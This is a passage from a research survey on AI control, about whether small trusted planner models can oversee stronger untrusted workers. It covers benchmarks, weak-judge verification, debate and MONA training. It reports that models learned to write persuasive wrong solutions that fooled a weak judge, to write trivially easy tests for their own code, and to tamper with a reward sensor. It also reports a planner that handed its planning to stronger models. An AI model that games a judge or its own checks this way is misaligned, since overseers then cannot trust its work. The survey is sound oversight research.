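*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao et al., 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter planner that works for up to 50 turns. At each turn, the planner reasons about the situation, calls one tool, and reads the tool's report before deciding what to do next. The tools include web search, a program for running code, and other models, which the planner calls with instructions. The planner sees the question, everything that has happened so far, the user's preferences and a written description of each tool. A language model writes the description of each worker model after reading that worker's attempts at ten sample tasks.

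The reward takes account of more than the answer:

R = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … if the answer is correct, and R = 0 if it is wrong.

Each m measures one feature of the attempt, scaled from 0 to 1 against other attempts in the same batch. The features are correctness, low cost, speed and how often the planner used each tool. Each p is the weight the user gives the corresponding feature. For instance, a company employee with confidential files might give weight to local search and none to web search. Su and colleagues varied the available tools and their prices during training so that the planner wouldn't settle into one fixed routine.

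The experiments include scores for both single models, so we can calculate the recovered share before and after training. The single models in the table could use web search and run code. Humanity's Last Exam has very hard academic questions, FRAMES has questions that require several Wikipedia articles, and τ²-Bench has customer service tasks.

| | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
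| 8-billion model alone | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 |
| GPT-5 alone | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 |
| 8-billion planner, untrained | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 |
| 8-billion planner, trained | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 |
| Recovered share, untrained | 85% | 89% | 85% |
| Recovered share, trained | 107% | 105% | 107% |

The trained planner leads GPT-5 by 2.0 to 2.5 points, which is too small to mean much. On the 824 FRAMES questions, for example, 2.3 points is roughly one standard error. The cost saving is more convincing, since a question cost 9.2 cents with the trained planner and 30.2 cents with GPT-5 alone, averaged over the first two benchmarks.

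The untrained planner's results are more surprising, since they look far better than those of other untrained weak planners. This seems to be because it passed most of the work to GPT-5, which it called six times per task on average. A planner can therefore get a high recovered share by handing the whole problem to the strong model, and the measure doesn't distinguish this from good planning. After training, the planner called GPT-5 only 1.6 times per task and used a wider mix of workers. The drop in GPT-5 calls may matter more than the extra points to a developer who wants to limit how much an untrusted model sees and does.

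GPT-5 was a poor planner in the same system. It scored 21.2 on Humanity's Last Exam when it could call other models, compared with 35.1 with basic tools. Su and colleagues attribute the drop to its tendency to call the weaker GPT-5-mini. Splitting the total loss into a structural part and a weak-planner part makes little sense here, because the trained weak planner did much better than GPT-5. The structural loss would be about 14 points and the weak-planner loss would be minus 16.

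Su and colleagues then replaced the workers with models that were not used in the planner's training, including Claude Opus 4.1. On Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 4.1 alone scored 19.8, the untrained planner with the new workers scored 12.6, and the trained planner with the new workers scored 22.0. Without GPT-5, the untrained planner did much worse than a single strong model, while the trained planner still did slightly better. This is good evidence that training taught the planner something general about using other models.

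### Choosing workers or dividing the work

A planner can improve by choosing better workers or by writing better briefs, and an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues helps separate the two. They retrained the Conductor without briefs. It still chose the workers, their order and what each could read, but every worker received the same instruction to solve the user's question. In this cheaper test, run on four benchmarks with the workers' reasoning turned down, the best single worker averaged 64.1, the Conductor without briefs 70.5 and the full Conductor 72.4. About three quarters of the full Conductor's gain over the best single worker remained when the planner could no longer divide the question into subtasks.

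The briefs mattered most for programming, where removing them lowered the score by 5.7 points, compared with less than one point on each of the other three benchmarks. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that programming problems come with many constraints and formatting rules, so careful instructions help more. If they are right, briefs should matter more in long projects than these averages imply.

Most of the trained Conductor's advantage over stronger planners also comes from having learned what its workers are good at. GPT-5 scored 82.9 on a programming benchmark when working alone, but only 67.4 when it took the Conductor's role and could choose from the three best workers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.3 as planner, and the trained Conductor scored 83.9. The Conductor had learned from hundreds of trials which models were good at this kind of programming, while GPT-5 and Gemini lacked that information.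 On the other three benchmarks in that comparison, Gemini came within three points of the Conductor or slightly beat it.

This kind of skill is of little use to a developer who has one trusted model and one much stronger untrusted model. With only one worker available, the planner can help only by dividing the work well. The Conductor's results with GPT-5 as its only worker suggest that training can keep a weak planner from making the results worse, but they show little benefit beyond that.

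There is some evidence that small models can learn to break up problems. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Divide-or-Conquer?*, separated reasoning tasks into breaking up the problem and solving it. They then distilled each ability into a smaller model by training it to imitate a larger one. The ability to break up problems transferred well and carried over to new tasks, datasets and models. The ability to solve them was harder to transfer without losing performance, and the distilled solver struggled with new tasks. They hypothesized that solving a problem requires a lot of knowledge about the subject, while breaking it up requires only general strategies.

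That division of labour is encouraging for a weak planner with strong workers, because the small model would need only the part that small models can learn. The hypothesis seems plausible for questions like those about the Earl of Eglinton's grandmother, where the wording shows the structure. It is less plausible for Liu's software bugs, where guessing the cause of a fault takes knowledge of the software, and research is probably more like the bugs.

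A planner may also learn less from imitation than from trial and error. Nie and colleagues trained their planner by ordinary imitation on the same data they used for reinforcement learning. On GSM Hard it scored 57.2%, below even the 60.6% without reinforcement learning, while reinforcement learning reached 76.6%. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), which trained a planner on successful runs in formal planning problems, describes this limit of imitation as a "teacher ceiling" and proposes reinforcement learning to get past it.

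### Longer tasks and newer workers

This kind of reinforcement learning needs tasks that a computer can mark quickly and repeatedly. Training the Conductor took over 50,000 plans (200 rounds of 256). The workers carried out each plan, and the result was checked against a known answer. A developer could not do the same with month-long projects that end in a report whose quality experts dispute. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their tests covered mostly question answering and reasoning, and that long-term planning may require changes to the method.

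Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) later applied the Conductor's method to harder tasks and newer models. It presents Fugu-Ultra, a trained planner whose workers include Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which the company describes as more powerful than the planner. Its training included longer tasks in which workers used tools over many turns. Fugu-Ultra beat the best of those three models on seven of eleven benchmarks, tied on one and fell short on three. It solved 73.7% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Pro, where Opus 4.8 solved 69.2%, but on Humanity's Last Exam it led by only 0.2 points. Sakana AI took the individual models' scores from their developers where it could, so differences in test conditions may account for some of the gaps.

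The same report describes a simpler planner, Fugu, which writes no briefs and only picks which worker acts next at each turn. It came within three points of Fugu-Ultra, or beat it, on nine of the eleven benchmarks, which again suggests that much of the benefit comes from choosing the right model. The largest exception was SWE-Bench Pro, where Fugu scored 59.0, almost 15 points below Fugu-Ultra and 10 below Opus 4.8 alone. Fugu and Fugu-Ultra also differ in other ways, but the results match the Conductor's pattern, in which briefs made the most difference in programming.

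In the longest test, a small research project, Fugu-Ultra and three single models each had 123 attempts, over about 14 hours, to improve the training of a small language model by changing its settings and code. Averaged over three runs, Fugu-Ultra reached an error of 0.9774 and the best single model 0.9781. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs of the same system, so the two effectively tied. The trained planner did keep up with strong single models over many experiments, but each experiment gave a clear numerical score and the goal never changed.

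Fugu-Ultra's workers were only partly short-horizon. Within one plan, each worker saw only the earlier results that the planner chose to share, because Sakana AI found that otherwise the first worker's approach determined how all the others worked. Between plans, workers could read the whole history of tool use. Without it, they repeated work that others had already done. The isolation that the safety argument requires was therefore useful within a plan but led to wasted work between plans.

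Other recent work also uses small planners, but the gap between planner and workers is far smaller than the one between the Conductor and GPT-5. The planner in *COLLATOR* (2026) has 7 billion parameters and its workers have 7, 14 or 32 billion. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) uses an 8-billion-parameter planner with six workers of roughly 4 to 14 billion. These systems are therefore better evidence about how to train planners than about how weak a planner can be.

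*AgentOrch* (2026) compares planning all at once, as the Conductor does, with planning step by step, as ToolOrchestra's planner does. In two model families, the gap between the two styles did not shrink consistently as the models grew. A developer therefore can't count on a somewhat larger trusted model to plan as well in advance as it would step by step, and would do better to let the planner read reports as they come in.

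### When the planner hands over the planning

One strategy the Conductor learned was to hand the planning to a stronger model, which defeats the purpose of putting a weak model in charge. On one programming problem, it told Gemini 2.5 Pro to analyse the problem and break it into subtasks, then told the next worker to follow Gemini's plan. Nielsen and colleagues call this "task abdication" and report that they saw it frequently and that it was one of their favourite strategies. That is understandable, since they wanted the best answers and Gemini plans better than the 7-billion-parameter Conductor.

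A milder form of this was part of the Conductor's success in programming, where its best results came from using Gemini and Claude as high-level planners before GPT-5 wrote the final code. Briefs also made the most difference in programming, so the strong workers seem to have supplied a good deal of the planning on the benchmark that most needed it.

This happens because a plan earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is right, regardless of which model decided how to get there. Training will therefore encourage the small model to hand the planning to a stronger one if that raises the chance of a right answer. Who makes the plan matters very little for a single programming question, but in a project that lasts for months, the untrusted model would hold the goal and decide what happens next, and the trusted model would only pass on the untrusted model's instructions.

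A developer could try to prevent this by adding a term to the reward that penalises briefs asking a worker for a plan. Su and colleagues showed that a reward can cover how the planner reaches an answer as well as whether the answer is right. On their measure of how well a system follows the user's preferences, training raised the small planner's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 25.3 to 46.7, while GPT-5 scored 34.6. The measure gives no credit for wrong answers, so some of that improvement comes from better accuracy.

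It is hard to decide what counts as a plan. "Develop an efficient algorithm" is a reasonable subtask, but in a short programming problem, finding the algorithm is most of the thinking. A strict penalty for delegating the planning would keep the planner from getting help it needs, and a lenient one would leave the strong models doing the planning. Any such penalty would probably also lower scores. The published results come from planners with no limit on how much they could delegate, so they may overstate how well a planner would do if it had to do the planning itself.

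### Whether a trained planner can still be trusted

Training changes the planner after developers have judged it trustworthy. None of the three 2025 papers tested whether training made their planners more or less trustworthy, so for now any answer has to rest on argument.

The most obvious worry is that training makes the planner better at getting stronger models to do things. Testing the small model by itself could miss this. ToolOrchestra's 8-billion-parameter model scored 4.7 on Humanity's Last Exam with basic tools before training, and 37.1 with training and stronger workers. If the planner is trusted because it is too weak to do harm, its ability should be judged by what it can do with its workers, which is much more than it can do alone.

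Untrusted models would also help determine what a trusted planner learns, which makes the training signal less reliable. Su and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether answers were correct, and in all three systems the reward depended on the strong workers' output. Distillation has the same weakness, because the small model copies a larger one. Checking the examples before training would reduce the problem where a check exists. In *Training the Orchestrator*, a program verified every plan before the planner learned from it. This was possible because the tasks were formal planning problems, and most projects don't allow that kind of proof.

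Developers can evaluate the planner again after training, which is a good answer to this concern when they trust the planner because it is weak. The model is still small, training can stop before the tests begin, and developers can run the same tests with and without the workers. The training is also modest. Nie and colleagues used one GPU hour, which seems unlikely to give a 7-billion-parameter model the ability to scheme competently. If it did, repeating the capability tests should reveal it.

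Nie and colleagues go further and argue that a trained weak planner is safer than an untrained strong one, because developers could train it specifically to avoid harmful workflows. They did not try this, and instead relied on isolated computing environments, automatic checks and manual inspection of the generated code. Their suggestion is reasonable, but developers would then be trusting the planner because of its training, not merely because it is weak, and would need evidence that the training worked.

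Evaluating the planner again works less well when developers trusted it because of long experience or extensive checks of its behaviour. That evidence applies to the old version, and developers would have to repeat the checks after every round of training. How often a planner needs retraining depends on its design. The Conductor identifies its workers only by number and learned their strengths by trial, so it needs retraining for a new set of workers. ToolOrchestra's planner is given descriptions of its workers and could use new ones without retraining, which would let developers keep the version they have already tested. They would still need to test it with the new workers, which change what it can accomplish.

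## Judging results the planner could not have produced

When a report comes in, the planner can accept it, reject it or edit it, and all three are riskier when the worker is the more capable model. If the planner accepts a wrong result, the error enters the plan and later briefs build on it. If it rejects a right one, the project has to run another worker session or abandons an approach that was working. If it edits the result, it replaces part of a stronger model's work with a weaker model's ideas. That is harmless when the planner only shortens a summary, but a change to the substance can turn a right result into a wrong one.

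Researchers usually ask weak judges only for a verdict of right or wrong, so there is little direct evidence about editing. One finding suggests that weak planners should edit sparingly. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that models checking a solution tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In 39% of the cases where they rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, their reasoning contained a mistake in their own solution. A planner that edited based on such a mistake could easily replace a right answer with a wrong one.

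### How accepted errors add up

Suppose a worker is right 80% of the time, and the planner accepts 95% of the right results and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 results, the planner accepts 76 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 90.5% of accepted results are right. If a task has ten steps that depend on one another, the chance that all ten accepted results are right is 0.905^10, or 37%. If the planner accepts only 10% of wrong results, 97.4% of accepted results are right and the chance for ten steps rises to 77%.

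| Right results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Accepted results that are right | Ten steps all right | Worker attempts for ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no judging) | 100% | 80% | 11% | 10 |
| 95% | 40% | 90.5% | 37% | 11.9 |
| 95% | 10% | 97.4% | 77% | 12.8 |
| 70% | 10% | 96.6% | 70% | 17.2 |

The planner in the last row rejects almost a third of the correct results. This adds four or five attempts but lowers the chance of success only from 77% to 70%. A weak planner should therefore err toward rejecting results, as long as worker sessions are cheap. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) makes the same point about systems that generate many candidate answers, where missing some correct ones is acceptable if the verifier's acceptances are reliable. But weak verifiers tend to accept too many wrong answers.

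The table assumes that every retry has the same 80% chance of being right. But a worker that failed because the step was too hard will probably fail again, and each retry gives the planner another chance to accept a wrong answer. If the worker can't do a step at all, a planner that accepts 40% of wrong results will accept one within three attempts 78% of the time, compared with 27% for a planner that accepts 10%. It would be sensible to limit retries and treat repeated rejections as a sign that the plan needs to change.

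### Results that a program can check

A program can check some results, for example by running tests on code, verifying a formal proof or measuring a trained model's score. The planner needs little ability to judge these results, because it only has to run the check and read the outcome.

The planner still has to choose the right check. In one experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but so simple that a bad program could pass them. A planner that lets workers write their own tests runs the same risk, and a weak planner may not notice what the tests leave out.

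Checking is easiest when an error breaks an explicit rule. Anyone can multiply two numbers to confirm that they are the factors of a third, even if the factors were very hard to find. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) says that false claims are easy to detect when they violate syntax, arithmetic, cited evidence or a formal specification, but that detecting others takes about as much expertise as producing the right answer. A planner that couldn't have designed an experiment may struggle to judge whether it rules out a rival explanation, because the planner may not think of that explanation.

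There is some evidence that models check difficult work better than they produce it. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models solved very hard mathematics problems and then marked each step of their own solutions. Their verdicts agreed with human annotators more often than their steps were correct, and *Hard2Verify* suggests from this that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the models they check. But this is weak evidence, because a model that called every step correct would agree with the annotators exactly as often as its steps were correct. Each model also checked its own work, so the result doesn't show that a weaker model could have checked it.

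Failing to find an error in a claim is also weaker evidence than a proof that has passed checking, because later attempts could still find one. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes the use of AI models in economic theory, treats the verifier's objections as leads for a person to investigate, since some are false alarms, such as demands for unnecessary generality. Some of the project's numerical checks used a single random seed, so they could have confirmed a claim by luck.

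Where the work allows it, a better approach is to accept a result only after it passes checks with a known error rate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes this for people who review a single model's answer. If there are five independent checks and a false claim passes each at most half the time, it passes all five at most about 3% of the time. The planner can then rely on the checks instead of on how convincing it finds the worker's explanation. But most research judgements don't have checks like these, so the planner will still have to judge some results by reading them.

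### Stronger workers make errors that are harder to see

Zhou and colleagues tested how well 14 open models and GPT-4o judged one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning without seeing the correct answers. Acceptance rates for correct solutions were mostly above 70%, but how often judges rejected wrong solutions depended heavily on which model had written them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a strong one, Qwen3-32B.

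The weaker models made more obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. When a stronger model missed a case early on, the rest of its solution was consistent with the mistake, so the solution looked sound. A weak planner will therefore find its workers' errors hardest to spot when the capability gap is large, which is when it most needs to rely on those workers.

With these rejection rates, judging adds almost nothing to the earlier example. If the worker is right 80% of the time and the planner accepts 95% of right results and 83% of wrong ones, 82% of accepted results are right. The chance of ten right steps is 14%, compared with 11% if the planner accepts everything. A weaker worker that is right only 60% of the time, but whose errors the planner accepts at the lower rate of 32%, also ends up with 82% of accepted results right. The stronger worker needs fewer attempts, but the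 accepted work is no better. (The measured rates come from problems on which every model made at least one mistake, so they may be too pessimistic for easy steps.)

Zhou and colleagues found something similar in practice. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B beat Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points, but the gap shrank to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions.

A somewhat better judge doesn't solve this. When strong models wrote the solutions, neither GPT-4o nor the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B raised the share of correct answers by more than about ten points, and the gap between the two judges narrowed. On hard problems, models that were better at solving problems were only slightly better at judging solutions. A developer who replaces a weak trusted model with a slightly stronger one may get better plans but not much better judgement of results.

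### Asking another worker for a critique

A planner that reads one worker's report has the judge's role in what oversight researchers call consultancy, where a single expert argues for an answer and a weaker judge decides whether to believe it. In 2024 experiments by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. The consultants had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so these results make consultancy look worse than it would be with ordinary workers.

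In debate, a second expert argues against the first. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes mixed results from 2024. Khan's team found that debate helped when the judge could not see the evidence, while Kenton's team found little or no benefit when the judge could see everything. A planner that receives only summaries is closer to the first situation, so a critic with access to the files might tell it about something the summaries left out.

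Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer. A strong model wrote a solution and argued for it. In the debate version, another copy of that model said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model then judged the solution. The critic could agree, so neither copy had to defend an answer it considered wrong. The last column of the table gives the change in the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score weights the judge's performance on right and wrong answers equally.

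| Task | Strong model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Visual logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Visual logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

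The two changes near zero are not statistically significant, and the first gain falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Gemini 3 Flash benefited even though it could solve only an eighth of the puzzles itself, which is encouraging for using planners to judge work they couldn't have produced.

In the three pairings that improved, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges did not reject many more right ones. Accepting wrong answers is the error that matters most for a long project. In the earlier example, cutting that share from 40% to 30% would raise the chance of getting all ten steps right from 37% to 47%.

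A critic seemed to help only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objection instead of trusting it. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the two that didn't improve met neither condition, so we can't tell which mattered more. A developer could test for both before using a model as planner.

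The benefit came almost entirely from the first critique. Further rounds of argument did not change the verdicts, and a second consultant arguing for its own answer did not provide the same benefit as a critic. A single critique suits short-horizon workers because critiquing one result is a bounded subtask. However, each result requires an extra session, and the critic is as untrusted as the worker it criticises.

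Critics may help people more reliably than they help models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Human accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after the debate, while a single consultant did not improve it. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though chance could explain the fall. The AI judges already knew most of the answers, so they had little room to improve, and recalling facts is a different task from checking a new result.

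Carro and colleagues also tested groups of three to seven judges. Weighted voting raised human accuracy from 46% to 65%, but no method of combining verdicts significantly improved the accuracy of AI groups. In groups made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. The pattern reversed in groups of different models. Several copies of a trusted model therefore probably won't make up for the weakness of one.

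### Training workers on weak judgements

Developers may also want to use the planner's judgements to train the workers. Burns and colleagues thought, roughly, that their weak-to-strong training worked because the strong model already has the relevant ability and the labels only need to bring it out. They also examined the danger that the strong model learns to copy its supervisor's mistakes.

In the image-recognition experiments of *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), the strong model recovered a steadily smaller share of the performance gap as its supervisor got weaker. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived bounds on the strong model's error and traced the main limitations to the weak model and the training objective. It also warned that a strong model trained for too long fits the weak model's errors.

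The largest improvement since then came from AI models doing the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong one with 4 billion, and asked them to train the strong model to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The Claude copies recovered 97% after five more days, for about $18,000.

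The 97% figure probably overstates what to expect on other tasks, because the team could submit predictions as often as it liked and see the score each time. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming, while the second-best method made programming worse. One of the methods gave no clear improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems.

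Several of these methods use the strong model to decide which weak labels to believe. One looks for a pattern in the strong model's internal activity that seems to track the truth, then gives more weight to labels that agree with it. This makes sense if the strong model already has the answer and only needs prompting to give it. But a developer who can't trust the strong model would be relying on it to correct the labels used to supervise it. Better training would also make workers right more often, but it wouldn't make the planner better at noticing when they are wrong.

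In those experiments the weak model's labels stayed fixed during training. The judge's mistakes matter more in reinforcement learning, because the worker keeps producing new answers and training rewards whichever ones the judge accepts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash and a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model solved competition-style mathematics problems. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each answer, and the model's reward was the share that marked the answer correct. The study used the true answers only to measure the results.

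The model improved at first, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that persuaded the judge. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model kept its best performance.

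| Problems solved | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge model solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
| Strong model trained on the judge's verdicts | 72.6% |
| Strong model trained with a critic | 74.7% |
| Strong model trained on the true answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the true answers. If the gap is measured from the weak judge's own score instead, training recovers about 56% without the critic and 76% with it. The 56% figure overstates how well training without the critic would work in practice, because developers without the true answers would not know when to stop training and could easily miss the peak.

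Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, and the simple method failed sooner. Adding a critique and a reply brought accuracy almost back to what the normal judge achieved with a critique alone. Replies added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' result. The results may differ because training changes how the models argue or because the weakened judge had so little ability.

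Critics can also learn to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain subtle errors. All of this work was in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones when a question has no clear right answer.

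### Approving one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues proposed a training method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), that closely fits the planner-worker arrangement. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose each step to maximise the total reward for the whole task, so the model can learn to take an early step that looks pointless or harmless but leads to a high reward later. If the reward is slightly wrong, the model may learn a plan that scores well but that nobody wanted.

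Under MONA, each step earns only its own reward:

reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how much a step will help with the rest of the task. Training is "myopic" because later rewards don't affect earlier steps, but the approval still takes a step's expected later effects into account. If the planner were the overseer, each worker would learn to take steps that the planner expects to be useful, and would get no extra reward for a step from later steps it had set up.

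In the programming experiment, the model received one reward for writing valid tests and another for writing a program that passed them. Ordinary training let the second reward influence the tests, so the model learned to make them easy. MONA used the same two rewards but kept them separate. The resulting model scored lower on its own tests and higher on good tests it had not seen. In a second experiment, models reviewed loan applications and were supposed to ignore nationality. Even with a monitor, ordinary training produced decisions that depended on nationality, while MONA did not.

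These tasks had only two steps, and Farquhar and colleagues prompted the programming model to write bad code so that training had something to improve. The experiments show that the method can work, but they provide little evidence about whether it would work on a long project.

Under MONA, the planner's foresight also limits what the workers learn. In a 2016 game of Go, AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a blunder to experts, who later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would be unlikely to teach such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. A weak planner could also fail to approve ideas that a human expert would recognise as good, so the worker would earn no approval for proposing them, even if it could.

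The severity of this limit depends on how the planner decides what to approve. In the safest version, the planner judges whether a step would help it finish the task by itself, so a strong worker would learn only what a weak model could use. Farquhar and colleagues usually prefer that the overseer estimate the step's value assuming the worker will carry on. This is less restrictive, because a planner can see that a step is promising without being able to complete the work.

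They also tested poor foresight in a simple grid game by adding random noise to the approval. The model could still learn the task, but as the noise increased, it needed to learn from rewards further ahead, which also made it more likely to learn to tamper with the sensor that determined its reward. A weak planner may therefore have to give up some of the protection to get useful workers. Its errors would probably do more damage than random noise, because noise tends to average out over many examples, while a planner that doesn't understand a technique will undervalue it every time.

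The planner could improve its estimates by looking at results, but basing approval on them weakens the method. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model completed the loan task, loan decisions again came to depend on nationality. A planner can still revise the project's plan when results arrive, but it can't use those results to decide how much to reward the steps that produced them.

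MONA doesn't address single steps that look good but aren't. A worker could still learn to write persuasive reports, as the model in Kenton and colleagues' experiment learned to write persuasive solutions. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. For a weak planner, that may mean very small steps, which would add to the overhead of splitting up the work. Workers could instead explain why a step is useful before the planner approves it, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this makes it easier for workers to win undeserved approval.

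## Taking advice from the stronger model, and who then decides

A weak planner can also ask a strong model what the project should do next. This could recover much of the performance lost by having a weak planner divide the work, because the strong model would do the thinking that the planner is worst at. But if the planner always follows the strong model's advice, the strong model is in effect making the decisions.

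How much control the planner gives up depends on what it asks for. If it asks for a hint about a step it is already working on, such as where in a program a fault might be, it still has to work out what to do with the hint. If it asks for several proposals and picks one, the strong model determines the options, and a weak planner is unlikely to think of any that were left out. If it asks for a complete plan and adopts it, the strong model also determines the order of the work and often what counts as finished. The planner can still stop the project, refuse a step and limit what each worker sees.

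### Hints that the planner can explain

The reader of Shlegeris's post who proposed a weak "driver" would let the strong model give hints only as next-token probabilities. The weak model could use a hint only if it could explain what the hint was for and why it was right. The reader expected this to be slow and to reduce quality, but thought it might be restrictive enough to use even with very capable models.

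The same person had already tried the idea in *An explanation for every token*. A hinting model lists its five most likely next tokens, and the driver explains which makes the most sense and picks it. This repeats with the longer text. The driver can also stop early or propose its own token. When asked for the capital of France, the hinting model gave "The" a probability of 99.4% and "Paris" 0.4%. The driver chose "Paris", explaining that an answer to such a question wouldn't start with "The".

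The reason is wrong, since "The capital of France is Paris" is a good answer, but the driver did act on it. In the other tests too, the driver always picked the token its reasoning supported, but that reasoning was often poor, and the output was often worse than either model could produce alone. In one short program, the driver introduced an error by replacing the hinted word "return" with a token of its own. Explaining every token also made the process 100 to 1,000 times slower and more expensive.

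In these tests, GPT-4 was the driver and took its hints from text-davinci-003, an older and weaker model, because no other model available to the author could follow the instructions reliably. A weak driver would have better hints to choose from, but if GPT-4 often spoiled the output, a weaker model probably would too.

Requiring an explanation keeps the driver in control by limiting the system to what the driver understands, but it also loses some of the knowledge that makes the strong model worth consulting. In the discussion under *An explanation for every token*, its author notes that the driver would probably miss a real pattern that the hinting model had picked up but the driver couldn't put into words.

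Longer hints would be more practical, but a long enough hint amounts to a full solution. The forum post *Are two potentially simple techniques an example of Mencken* suggests a test for this. A third model, weaker than the one receiving the help, tries the task with the strong model's help and without it. If it succeeds only with the help, the strong model has made the problem too easy. A developer could run the same test on the advice a planner receives, at least for tasks with checkable answers.

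### Advice on request

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a looser arrangement offered to developers. A smaller Claude model runs the whole task, using the tools and reading the results, and consults the larger Opus 4.6 when it reaches a decision it can't settle. Opus receives the context of the task and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, typically in 400 to 700 tokens. It never uses the tools. The smaller model decides when to consult Opus, and the developer can cap the number of consultations.

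On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, Haiku 4.5 answered 19.7% of 1,266 questions alone and 41.2% with advice. That gain is too large to be due to chance, and here the weaker model was the one in charge. The larger Sonnet 4.6 gained only 2.7 points from advice on a set of 300 software problems. Its two scores aren't quite comparable, because Sonnet used extended reasoning when working alone but not with an adviser.

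Anthropic, which sells both models, gives no score for Opus alone, so we can't calculate how much of the gap between Haiku and Opus the advice closed. It reports that Haiku with advice scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone, which puts Sonnet at about 58%. Replacing Haiku with Sonnet, the middle model, therefore raised the score more than giving Haiku advice from Opus, the strongest. A developer who could establish trust in a somewhat better planner might gain more by switching to it than by giving the old planner an adviser.

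Haiku did all the work itself, so the experiment shows the value of advice when there are no strong workers. The adviser also saw the context of the task, which a short-horizon worker would not see. A planner could send its adviser a summary instead, but the advice would probably be worse.

### Choosing among proposals

A planner that chooses between plans has to judge them before anyone has tried them. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such judgements predict success. Gemma-4-26B, an open model, graded plans from 0 to 3 for tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The correlation between a plan's grade and the task's success was never above 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But the average grades were mostly above 2.4, and grades that hardly vary can't predict much, so the low correlation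 may understate how well the model can judge plans.

Models were also poor at choosing how to plan. Oota and colleagues let three models pick one of four approaches for each task, such as fixing all the steps in advance or dividing the task into subgoals. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test set, the model would have done better by always using whichever single approach turned out best. The largest gap was 20 points (72% against 92%), but the winning approach there ran several candidate plans for each task. On software repairs, where the best approach did not have that advantage, the gap was under four points.

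A weak planner that can't tell which proposal is better gains little control over the project's direction by choosing one, because the strong model wrote them all and the choice is close to random. The planner might do better with criteria it can check, such as what a plan costs, which files it needs and whether its steps can be undone. It can use these to rule out plans the developer wouldn't want, though not to identify the best one.

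### Passing on the whole problem

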